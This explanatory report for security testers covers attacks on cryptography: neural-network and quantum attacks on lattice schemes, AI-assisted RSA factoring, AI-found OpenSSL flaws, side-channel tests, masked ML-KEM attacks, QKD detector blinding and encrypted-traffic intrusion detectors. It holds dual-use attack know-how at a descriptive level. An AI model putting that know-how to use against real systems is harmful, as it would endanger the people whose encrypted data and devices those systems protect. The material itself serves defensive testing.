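Suppose a secret consists of two numbers, 2 and 5, and arithmetic wraps around at 17 as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. An eavesdropper who does not know the secret sees two equations:

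4*x* + 7*y* = 9

3*x* + 2*y* = 16

The first equation is true because 4 × 2 + 7 × 5 = 43, and 43 − 34 = 9. Solving the pair with school algebra gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 5.

Now suppose that the publisher adds a random error of −1, 0 or 1 to each result before releasing the equations, and the first result becomes 10. This error of one makes the same algebra give *x* = 11 and *y* = 0, which is completely wrong. A third noisy equation, 5*x* + *y* = 14, exposes the mistake, because the wrong pair gives 4, while the true secret gives 15, which is within one of 14. Extra equations therefore help an eavesdropper check a guess, but not decide which guess to try. There are only 289 possible pairs here, so the eavesdropper can try them all.

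The smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns instead of two, and its arithmetic wraps around at 3,329. Each unknown is a whole number from −3 to 3, which allows about 2^1437 possible secrets. The lattice attacks are much faster than trying them all. They treat the noisy results as a point close to a lattice point, and try to find that lattice point.

ML-KEM saves space and time by using equations whose coefficients follow a pattern. A table of 512 equations in 512 unknowns has 262,144 coefficients, but ML-KEM produces them all from 1,024 numbers by shifting the numbers and changing some signs. In the official security analysis of Kyber, quoted by the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the designers said that the best known attacks did not use this pattern, so they estimated Kyber's security as if the pattern were absent.

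### Neural networks trained on noisy equations

Since 2022 researchers have trained neural networks to attack learning with errors. The first attack, *SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022), collects many noisy equations that share one secret and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each equation's result from its coefficients. If the network learns to do this even slightly better than chance, the testers can use it to look for the secret. They input coefficients that are all zero except one. If the corresponding entry of the secret is zero, the prediction stays near zero; otherwise it tends to move away. Repeating this for each entry gives a candidate secret, which the testers check against the original equations.

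*SALSA* worked with up to 128 unknowns, but only when each entry of the secret was 0 or 1 and at most four were 1, and it needed millions of equations. A successor, *SALSA PICANTE* (2023), reached 350 unknowns with up to 60 ones, and needed only four equations per unknown because it combined those equations to generate its training data. *SALSA VERDE* (2023) reached 512 unknowns and could also recover some secrets with negative or slightly larger entries. *SALSA FRESCA* (2024) reached 1,024 unknowns. The attacks on these larger problems relied on arithmetic that wraps around at much larger numbers than ML-KEM's 3,329, which makes the noise relatively smaller and the problem easier.

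Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) compared several attacks at standard parameter sizes. The main public contest at the time, the Darmstadt Lattice Challenge, left out the small secrets and structured equations that real schemes use. With the dimensions and modulus of the smallest version of ML-KEM, a *SALSA* attack and a related statistical attack recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack recovered none in more than 1,100 hours.

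A real secret of that size has about 350 nonzero entries. ML-KEM chooses the entries at random, and the chance that it would produce a secret with 11 or fewer nonzero entries is below 1 in 2^770. The networks therefore solve a full-size problem, but with a secret that is far easier to find, much as the AES attack breaks seven rounds. They do not threaten ML-KEM, but are more relevant to schemes for computing on encrypted data, some of which run faster by using secrets that are mostly zeros.

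Outsiders have had trouble joining this work because preparing the equations takes a lot of computing and specialist knowledge. *TAPAS* (2025) supplies ready-made sets of equations and baseline results so that AI researchers can try new attacks. The most important AI results of 2026 came instead from language models that read the literature and worked out new mathematics.

### A new quantum algorithm for structured lattices

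On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. Anthropic had given some of them in advance to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the repeating pattern in lattices like ML-KEM's, a structure the Kyber designers had been able to ignore.

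The algorithm's running time depends on the degree, *n*, which is the length of each repeating block of numbers, and the rank, *k*, which is the number of such blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly *n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*), where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed and *n* grows, the running time rises much more slowly than an exponential, and much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

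ML-KEM, though, keeps *n* at 256 and raises *k* from 2 to 3 or 4 for higher security. The factor poly(*k*) is in the exponent, so it has an enormous effect on the number of operations. For example, with simple constants, 256^8 is 2^64, but multiplying the exponent by 16 makes it 2^1024. CIRG's members, who used AI models to help optimise the attack, found that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest ML-KEM. The older attacks need far fewer operations, but still too many to carry out.

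The computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his account as the details emerged. Before the papers appeared, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the problems behind these standards could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, reproduced in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he said that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce the resources needed for higher ranks. CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future but does not know whether it will come to need fewer resources than the older attacks on ML-KEM.

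Anthropic supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so an unnoticed gap like Chen's is much less likely. Richard DeMillo argues in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that a checked theorem may not match every claim in the accompanying paper, and that an attack that scales better in theory is not necessarily practical. Anthropic itself said the attack was impractical at ML-KEM's sizes.

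The papers also contain good news. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers, and none using quantum computers on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating structure. Other results in the set strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for them, and wants AI companies to publish more evidence like it by reporting which schemes they tried to break, which held, and how much effort they spent. That would make an unsuccessful attack by an AI model much easier to interpret.

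Advice to users differed slightly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, told people already using ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. CIRG recommended the highest security level each application can support, and hybrids, which combine schemes that depend on different mathematics. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quoted Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two main standards over the long run.

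### Two RSA records in sixteen days

AI can also make an old attack cheaper without changing its mathematics. The record for the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September using the company's Devin agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

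The best public method for factoring large numbers with ordinary computers takes roughly exp(1.92 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)) operations, where *N* is the number to factor and ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now do it. A 2,048-bit key, the common size today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit September record.

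These trial attacks provide evidence about security because they succeeded and the method is old enough that how much computing power it needs is well understood. They show that 1,024-bit keys are unsafe. They support confidence in 2,048-bit keys only against attackers who use the same method on ordinary computers.

### The weaknesses announced in December

The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are of a different kind. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They also ruled out any connection with the lattice papers, which Otto and others had linked to the government's warning a few days earlier.

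The two companies did not name the algorithms, estimate the resources an attack would need or give exact dates for the discoveries, and they are withholding their methods. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

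Governments confirmed the discovery but played down the immediate danger. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move immediately. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, asked for a "measured approach". *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026) relays a newspaper report that the NSA also wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies' statement announced no pause.

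The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda based his inference about 256-bit curves on instructions from the NSA, which asked organisations to list their uses of elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. The agency still allows P-384 and RSA during the transition. The security firm Bitsight, quoted in *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), read the instructions as only a guide to making an inventory. According to Tsai, Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The available evidence fits Valsorda's reading well, but his reading remains a guess, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a break of any encryption in use.

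If the guess is right, it would be a severe example of why past tests cannot guarantee security. Cryptographers proposed elliptic curves in 1985. For well-chosen curves, they still base the security level on an attack from 1978, which takes about 2^128 operations for a 256-bit curve. Decades of failed attempts to find a better attack looked like strong evidence that the curves were secure. But the companies say that the weaknesses they found have always existed, so earlier attackers missed them in the affected algorithms, whichever those are. An attacker with a new model may succeed where they did not.

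The clinic's testers cannot test for an attack that is still secret, but they can prepare for one. They can find every place where the clinic uses RSA or elliptic curves and measure how long a replacement takes. They can also check that the connection between the two sites uses a hybrid key exchange. Current browsers, for example, can combine X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with ML-KEM, so someone who records the traffic must break both to read it. A hybrid key exchange protects only the secrecy of the traffic. Most websites still prove their identity with older signatures, so an attacker who could forge those might impersonate a site during a live connection.

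### Simulated quantum attacks

No existing quantum computer can run a serious attack on modern public-key encryption, so some researchers simulate one on ordinary computers. An exact simulation generally has to keep track of 2^*q* numbers for *q* qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. At 16 bytes per number, 50 qubits need about 18 million gigabytes of memory, and an attack on a 2,048-bit RSA key needs more than a thousand error-corrected qubits. A simulation can therefore factor a small number like 15, which shows that the program follows the algorithm correctly but not how well a real key would withstand an attack.

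Simulating a full quantum decryption quickly on an ordinary computer also faces a logical obstacle, because the simulation would recover the key and so break the encryption without any quantum hardware.

Other simulations skip the quantum calculation and assign the attacker a speed or a chance of success. For example, a program might represent a quantum attacker by halving the length of every symmetric key and leaving ML-KEM untouched. It will report that ML-KEM survives because the programmer assumed so, and running it a million times adds no evidence. If the program simulates a real quantum algorithm instead, the assumption lies in the choice of algorithm. Shor's algorithm, the standard quantum attack on RSA, does not apply to ML-KEM's problem, so it was certain to fail. And a simulation written in October 2026 could not have included the lattice algorithm that Anthropic published in November.

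A quantum resource estimate counts the qubits and operations that an attack needs for a particular algorithm and key size, including the extra qubits that correct errors. It also states the assumptions made about the hardware. If those assumptions hold, the attack would work with the estimated resources. The estimate is useful because others can check the count without having the machine. Cloudflare, for instance, estimated that the new lattice attack needs at least billions of error-corrected qubits. *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), from Cloudflare, describes the attack's running time as longer than the life of the galaxy.

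Estimates of the computing resources needed to break encryption can fall quickly, because a better algorithm may need far less. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated in 2019 that a quantum computer with 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the requirement to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, under similar hardware assumptions. The clinic can use figures like these to decide how soon to replace RSA, provided it treats them as the most an attacker would need.

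## Testing cryptographic software and hardware

The clinic could set up its servers for a hybrid key exchange and still not get one. In March 2026, the OpenSSL project disclosed a flaw in how servers using its encryption library choose a key-exchange method. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, a list of flaws affecting version 3.5, explains that one way of editing the server's list of methods erased the ranking within it. If the other machine then opened with an offer of X25519 alone, the server could accept it, even though both machines supported X25519 combined with ML-KEM. The connection would work normally, but someone recording the traffic would need to break only the elliptic curve to read it.

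ML-KEM itself was sound, but a sound algorithm becomes an unsafe product when programmers skip a step, accept an input they should reject, or let a secret affect something an outsider can measure. OpenSSL reported a clearer case in June 2026, in its code for AES-OCB rather than in AES itself. AES-OCB is a way of encrypting long messages with AES that also detects tampering, and it needs a different starting value for each message. One of OpenSSL's two ways to run it silently discarded that value, so every message under the same key used the same one. This could expose the contents and let anyone who captured one message forge others. The flaw probably affected few products, because OpenSSL's documentation advised against the faulty function and web encryption does not use AES-OCB.

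### Known answers, malformed inputs and proofs

The simplest check is a known-answer test. Testers give the software a key and a message from a published list and compare its output with the correct one. This catches most mistakes in the arithmetic, but it covers only the cases on the list and the function that the testers call. A known-answer test of AES-OCB would have passed if it called the recommended function.

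Tests that use only valid messages also miss software that accepts invalid ones. In another flaw from June 2026, OpenSSL's code for two other AES modes never calculated the expected authentication tag, a short value that reveals tampering, when a message was empty. An attacker could send an empty message with an all-zero tag and any unencrypted header, and some applications would accept it as genuine. Wycheproof, a public collection of test cases based on known mistakes, includes many inputs that software should reject. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in its *2025 Year in Review* that it used Wycheproof to find two flaws in elliptic, a popular JavaScript library. One of them could allow forged signatures.

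Where nobody has published the right answer, testers can give the same input to several libraries and look for disagreements. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes doing this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The tests found a fault in a Python library's encryption code and several in the handling of certificates, the files that tie a public key to a website's name. This method cannot find a mistake that all the libraries share.

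A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs, usually made by altering valid ones, and detects crashes or forbidden memory access. Its findings are useful because each comes with an input that reproduces the fault. However, it would normally miss the AES-OCB flaw, because the program kept running and returned what looked like properly encrypted data. It also finds only the faults that its harness, the small program that delivers the inputs, can reach.

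Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to find remotely exploitable bugs in a heavily reviewed C library. The model built a full fuzzing lab in under a day. The firm estimates that this would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. One of the lab's test harnesses imitated an operating system that temporarily refuses to accept more data, which pushed the library into states that earlier tests had not reached. A flaw that OpenSSL rated High in September 2026 arises in this kind of state. While a message was only half sent, a timer could resend an older message starting from the wrong position, and the reply might include other contents of the server's memory.

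Formal verification can show more than any number of trials because it covers every possible input. Engineers write a precise statement of what the code should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code always does it. Such a proof would rule out the mistake with empty messages if the statement covered tags, but a correct proof would still miss the flaw if the statement covered only the recommended way of running AES-OCB.

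A proof about source code may also not hold for the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. Programmers often write cryptographic code to take the same time whatever the secret is, and compilers can undo this when they optimize for speed. Trail of Bits has added a feature to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, to prevent this. Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to get a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accepted.

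### What AI found in OpenSSL

An AI code reviewer reads the source code, preferably with the project's documentation, and lists suspected flaws. It can detect that a program does the wrong thing without crashing, even if nobody has written a formal statement of what the program should do. The flaws it misses are harder to characterize than those a fuzzer misses, because a model may overlook a flaw for no clear reason. It may also report flaws that do not exist.

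The best-documented results concern OpenSSL. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, says the system found three flaws in OpenSSL within eight days in August 2025. OpenSSL published twelve more in January 2026. AISLE's system had found all twelve, although OpenSSL also credits an outside researcher with one. After a further release in April, Fort counted 20 in total in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*.

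OpenSSL rated only one of the 20 flaws as High severity. OpenSSL's code for reading a format used in secure email copied a value from the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fitted. An attacker needed no key to exploit this and might have been able to run code on the victim's machine. According to AISLE's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), people quickly published working exploits. Three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000 and had gone undetected through more than two decades of audits and millions of processor-hours of fuzzing.

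As a rough comparison, Trail of Bits' *OpenSSL* (2023), the report of an earlier human audit, lists 23 issues from nine weeks of work, of which four were medium severity, six low and the rest informational. According to OpenSSL (2024), none received a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, whereas all 20 of AISLE's have one. But the audit concentrated on one part of the library, while AISLE's system searched for months, so these figures cannot be used to judge which is more productive per hour or per dollar.

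*AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), a post from AISLE, explains that people choose the system's targets and oversee its work, but the system does the search itself. For important software, people also review the reports and fixes, though their review rarely changes anything. OpenSSL's maintainers then had to confirm each flaw, decide how serious it was and prepare a release. They adopted AISLE's patches for ten of the 20 flaws, in some cases after small changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* mentions six more problems that AISLE caught in new code before OpenSSL released it.

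Other groups soon reported flaws too. In June 2026, OpenSSL published 15 flaws in version 3.5 and credited Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, alone or with others, for seven of them. For an eighth, the only one rated High, it credited Thai Duong of the security firm Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". Between March and November, the project published 53 flaws affecting that version, two rated High and eight Moderate. The credits usually name people and seldom their tools, so readers can't tell from the list how many of the 53 an AI system found.

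Independent teams increasingly find the same flaws. AISLE reported a memory error in OpenSSL's AES code on 6 January 2026, and Gaynor reported the same error 63 days later. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits both. Eight people are credited with another flaw in the April release. If that many defenders can find a flaw within a few months, an attacker with similar tools probably can too, and may have found it first.

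Smaller libraries have had less scrutiny and can have worse flaws. In *AI meets Cryptography 1*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) confirmed seven bugs that AI agents found in CIRCL, an experimental library from Cloudflare. Cloudflare has since fixed them all. In one, code that splits an RSA signing key among several holders handled some numbers in a format that keeps only about 16 digits, far too few for cryptography. Another bug completely defeated the access rules in a scheme that lets only people with certain attributes, such as a job title, decrypt a file.

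### False alarms and what a confirmed flaw proves

A count of accepted flaws is not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, which also requires the number of reports that were wrong. In the first week of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, engineers and AI models examined 19 open-source projects and submitted 64 code changes. Maintainers had accepted 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits published its post. Many of the other 27 were still under review, so they were not necessarily mistakes. More importantly, the maintainers never saw the raw output, because Trail of Bits engineers first checked every security finding by hand. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that the models produce many false positives.

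The models also misjudge severity. Trail of Bits found that they rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. General instructions for filtering reports helped somewhat, but a project's own documentation of which threats it takes seriously helped far more. People disagree about severity as well. OpenSSL gave a Low rating to the memory error that AISLE and Gaynor both found, because an attacker could exploit it only in narrow conditions, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 out of 10.

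The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, closed their bug reward scheme in February 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on a curl developer's blog, the reports had become more numerous but also better. Trail of Bits says the most demanding work now comes after a bug is found, when someone has to confirm it, judge its severity and write a patch that the maintainers will accept. The clinic should budget for this work too, because it will learn very little from an AI reviewer's list of 200 suspected flaws in the key server if nobody has time to check them.

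A confirmed flaw in deployed code is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. Benchmark designers usually know the answers in advance, and the model's training data may include the same or similar problems. Nobody knew beforehand about the flaws in AISLE's January findings. OpenSSL's maintainers had nothing to gain from exaggerating them, and the faulty code was already in use. Each finding therefore shows both that the tool can find such a flaw and that real systems had one.

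Confirming flaws does not show how many remain. One commenter on Schneier's blog objected that finding some flaws is a bogus measure of success, because only the ones left behind matter. The overlap between two separate reviews gives an estimate of how many are left. Suppose two reviewers examine the clinic's key server separately, and one finds 12 flaws and the other finds ten, with four in common. The second reviewer found a third of the first one's flaws, so the second reviewer's ten are perhaps a third of the total, or about 30 flaws in all. Together the reviewers found 18, which leaves around 12. The estimate assumes that what one reviewer misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Two reviewers who use the same AI model will find many of the same flaws, which makes the estimate of what remains too low.

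For the same reason, an AI review that finds nothing should reassure the clinic only a little. AISLE says its system found six flaws in curl in 2026 after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE has a commercial interest in that comparison, but curl's maintainers fixed all six.

### Leaks through time and power

Cryptographic code can return the right answer every time and still reveal its key. In September 2026, OpenSSL disclosed three timing leaks in its signature code. Each signature requires a new secret number, and the calculation time depended slightly on that number. An attacker who timed a great many signatures could combine the measurements to recover the private key.

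A timing test runs the same operation many times with different secrets and looks for a consistent difference in duration. The result applies to the processor and compiled program tested. One of the September leaks affected SM2, a Chinese elliptic-curve standard, only on ARM64 and RISC-V processors, where OpenSSL used a faster version of the calculation. Testers who timed the same release on an ordinary Intel server would not have run the faulty code. AISLE had reported a different timing leak in SM2 on 64-bit ARM processors a year earlier, and fixing that leak had not removed this one.

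An attacker who can get close to a chip can also measure its power use or its radio emissions. The standard leakage test looks for any link between such measurements and the data. Testers record one trace, a series of thousands of measurements, each time the chip performs the operation. They give it the same fixed input for about half the traces and random inputs for the rest, mixing the two kinds in random order. Then, at each point in the trace, they calculate

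*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average measurements for fixed and random inputs, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of traces. The bottom of the fraction is roughly how far apart chance alone would put the two averages. If *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any point, the device fails.

Suppose the averages at one point are 50.2 and 50.0, and both standard deviations are 4. With 10,000 traces of each kind, *t* is about 3.5 and the device passes. With 20,000 of each, *t* is 5 and the same device fails. A pass therefore means only that the testers found no difference detectable with that many traces, and an attacker may collect more.

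A device that passes may still be insecure for other reasons. The basic test compares averages, so it misses a secret that changes the spread of the measurements but not their average. It also checks each point in a measurement separately, while an attacker may combine several. Moving the probe or choosing a different fixed input might also reveal a leak that the test missed. A failure shows that the measurements depend on the data, but not that anyone could recover a key from them.

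Testers can also get false alarms. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and nothing leaks, a single point exceeds the threshold about once in 150,000 tests. But a trace may have 20,000 points, and if these were independent, at least one would exceed the threshold in about 13% of tests. Neighbouring points tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the false alarm rate. Testers raise the rate when they check the result repeatedly during recording and stop once it looks conclusive.

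In *The Price of Peeking*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) measured how repeated testing affects false alarms on recordings of ML-KEM. They replaced the labels on the recordings with random ones, so any alarm had to be false. Across the recordings, testing once at the end gave false alarms in at most 4.7% of trials, while testing repeatedly gave them in 2.7% to 12.9%.

Their alternative treats the test as a series of bets. A trained model guesses each trace's label, and an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money bets on the guesses. If the traces contain no information about the labels, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Testers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop as soon as the gambler reaches 20 units. On artificially degraded recordings, this method took 1.68 to 2.38 times as many traces as a comparable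 test with the number of traces fixed in advance. On clear recordings, it often stopped early, after a median of 62 to 72 traces for the reference version of ML-KEM and 146 to 316 for a faster version.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a simple linear model to detect a connection between the signal and a number the chip was using. They did not try to recover a key, so these small numbers do not mean that an attacker could steal one with 72 traces. The software also had no protection against side channels, and all the recordings came from one small processor with the probe in one position.

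### Neural networks against protected ML-KEM

Designers often protect a chip by masking, which means the chip splits each secret value into random pieces, called shares, and works on them separately. Fifth-order masking uses six shares, and an attacker who learns any five of them learns nothing about the value. The basic leakage test may find nothing on such a chip, because no single share depends on the secret.

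Neural networks can learn to combine the faint signals from all the shares. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) cites several attacks on masked versions of ML-KEM, including *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*. In that work, Elena Dubrova and colleagues trained networks on power traces from a small ARM processor running Kyber, as ML-KEM was then called. Because training a network against six shares from scratch is difficult, they started with fewer shares and copied part of each trained network into the next, which handled one more share.

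The networks recovered individual bits of the 256-bit secret message, from which both sides derive their shared key, with a probability above 99%. If the probability were exactly 99% for each bit and errors were independent, an attacker would recover the whole message about 8% of the time, and could raise that rate by measuring the same decryption repeatedly. Masking up to fifth order therefore did not protect this software, although it made the attack harder to prepare.

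Such a result may not carry over to other chips if the network was trained on the same chip it attacked. Chips of the same model differ slightly, and the network may be relying on the peculiarities of that one. For a convincing test, testers should therefore train the network on one chip and attack another, as a real attacker usually must. They should also report the number of traces used for training separately from the number used in the attack, because an attacker can record as many as they like on their own chip but perhaps only a few on the victim's.

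More elaborate models do not always detect leaks better. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis cite a comparison by Chowdhury and Oswald that included detectors based on trained classifiers. In that comparison's scenarios, two classical statistical tests were the most robust, one of them a simple point-by-point test corrected for the number of points.

These attacks matter to the clinic mainly where a thief could get hold of the hardware. A key server in a locked room is hard to measure at close range, but if the clinic gave its doctors smart cards containing keys, a thief could take one home and measure it for a week.

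### A perfect simulation of the wrong device

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties create a shared secret key by sending single photons. Its security depends on physics instead of a hard mathematical problem. Its best-known protocol, BB84, is simple enough to simulate exactly, which makes it a good example of what a simulator can miss.

The sender, Alice, encodes each random bit in a photon using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver, Bob, also picks a setting at random for each photon. He reads the right bit if his setting matches Alice's and gets a random result otherwise. Afterwards they announce their settings publicly, but not the bits, and keep only the bits where the settings matched.

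Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, measures every photon and sends Bob a new one based on her result. She doesn't know Alice's settings, so she guesses wrong half the time. After a wrong guess, her new photon gives Bob a random bit, which is wrong half the time. Eve therefore causes errors in 25% of the bits that Alice and Bob keep. If they compare 20 of those bits, the chance that all 20 agree is (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%, so they have about a 99.7% chance of detecting her.

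If Eve intercepts only one photon in ten, the error rate in the same model falls to 2.5%, and comparing 20 bits reveals at least one error only about 40% of the time. Real links also produce some errors without an eavesdropper, so Alice and Bob have to compare many more bits and estimate the error rate. A simulator can handle all of this correctly, but its programmer has to assume that Bob's detectors respond to single photons as the theory requires.

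Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, tested that assumption on two commercial QKD devices, one from ID Quantique and one from MagiQ Technologies. They found that steady bright light stopped the detectors from responding to single photons. The detectors then behaved like ordinary light sensors, which register a pulse only if it is bright enough.

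Eve can take advantage of this by measuring Alice's photons as before and sending Bob bright pulses instead of single photons. If Bob's setting matches hers, the whole pulse reaches one detector and registers as the bit she chose. If it does not match, the pulse splits between two detectors and neither half is bright enough to register, so Bob never gets the random results that would have exposed her. He misses half the pulses, but he expects to lose far more photons than that on a normal link. In the formula, the chance that a compared bit agrees rises from 3/4 to 1, so Alice and Bob cannot detect Eve by comparing bits, however many they compare.

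Lydersen and colleagues demonstrated control of the detectors and worked out how an eavesdropper would use it, but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for either product. Such a device had already been built in another experiment, for a research system 290 metres long. Lydersen and colleagues judged that repeating this on a commercial system would add little, and that the effort should go into fixing the vulnerability. They told both companies before publishing. ID Quantique introduced countermeasures, while MagiQ said it had discontinued the model.

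An obvious defence is a light meter at the input to Bob's receiver that raises an alarm if too much light arrives. Lydersen and colleagues said this seemed adequate against blinding, but warned that some control pulses might be too faint for the meter to detect. They also wanted the security proof to include the meter's readings, and admitted they did not know how to design a hack-proof detector.

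Specialists then argued over whether existing detectors would resist bright light if operated properly. The reference list of *Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light* (2008, later updated) includes a 2011 paper defending the detectors, a critical comment on it and a reply. *Countermeasure against tailored bright illumination attack for DPS-QKD* (2013) proposed a defence for a different protocol. The problem persisted at least until 2019, when an experiment cited in *Statistical Random Number Generator Attack against the Kirchhoff-Law-Johnson-Noise (KLJN) Secure Key Exchange* (2021) used bright light to control the ID210, another commercial detector.

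A more thorough remedy changes the protocol so that nobody has to trust the detectors. In measurement-device-independent QKD, which physicists proposed in 2012, Alice and Bob both send light to a station between them. Even if Eve runs the station and its detectors, she cannot learn the key without causing errors. The proof holds only if Alice's and Bob's light sources behave as described, and by 2019 researchers had published an attack that interferes with the source by shining a laser into it.

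## Testing machine-learning detectors that watch encrypted traffic

The clinic's intrusion detector has to spot a thief from what remains visible when traffic is encrypted. Web traffic uses TLS, a protocol that opens each connection with a handshake in which the two machines agree on keys. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026), a study of the traffic that AI agents produce, reports that sensors could still see the handshakes, the address and port at each end, and measurements such as packet sizes and timing. The handshake often includes the website's name in plain text, and the list of encryption methods that a program offers can identify the program.

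### From packets to an alarm

Suppose malware on a receptionist's computer contacts the thief's server every minute for instructions. Security specialists call this regular signal a beacon. Most of what the thief does next, including moving to other machines, depends on this channel. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) describes detectors of a typical design for this kind of traffic, trained on 62 recordings of real intrusions involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool.

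Software copies the packets and groups them into flows. A flow is all the traffic between the same two addresses and ports until the connection has been silent for two minutes or has lasted half an hour. The software then turns each flow into a row of numbers, called features. In this study, 57 features describe the flow itself, such as its duration and average packet size. Nine more describe how regularly the same two machines contact each other, which should reveal a beacon. Another 16 come from the handshake.

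A trained model converts the row of features into a score. One of the models is a random forest, a collection of 300 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and its score is the average of their outputs. If the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set each model's threshold so that only 1% of a sample of normal traffic triggered a false alarm. On traffic recorded later, the false-alarm rate rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

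### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 96.5% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of normal connections, and one connection in 10,000 is an attack. A million connections then include 100 attacks and 999,900 normal connections. On average the detector catches 96.5 of the attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

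96.5 / (96.5 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0096

or about 1%. Someone who investigates 100 alarms will typically find one attack.

The clinic set a limit of two false alarms a day. If its network makes 100,000 connections a day, this detector would produce about 1,000 false alarms. To meet the limit, its false-alarm rate would have to be 500 times lower, at 0.002%.

Published scores can hide this problem. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks caught). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low. The detector in the example has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.98 when half the connections in a test are attacks, but its F1 score falls to 0.02 when one in 10,000 is an attack. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) used equal numbers of attacks and normal flows, and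 they warn readers not to treat their precision figures as estimates for a real network.

The share of attacks in a dataset depends on what researchers count. In Nguyen-Huu and colleagues' recordings, 55.1% of flows were malicious. When they grouped the flows by the machines and port involved, only 4.2% of the groups were malicious, because a few malicious servers accounted for thousands of flows.

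### Replaying recorded attacks

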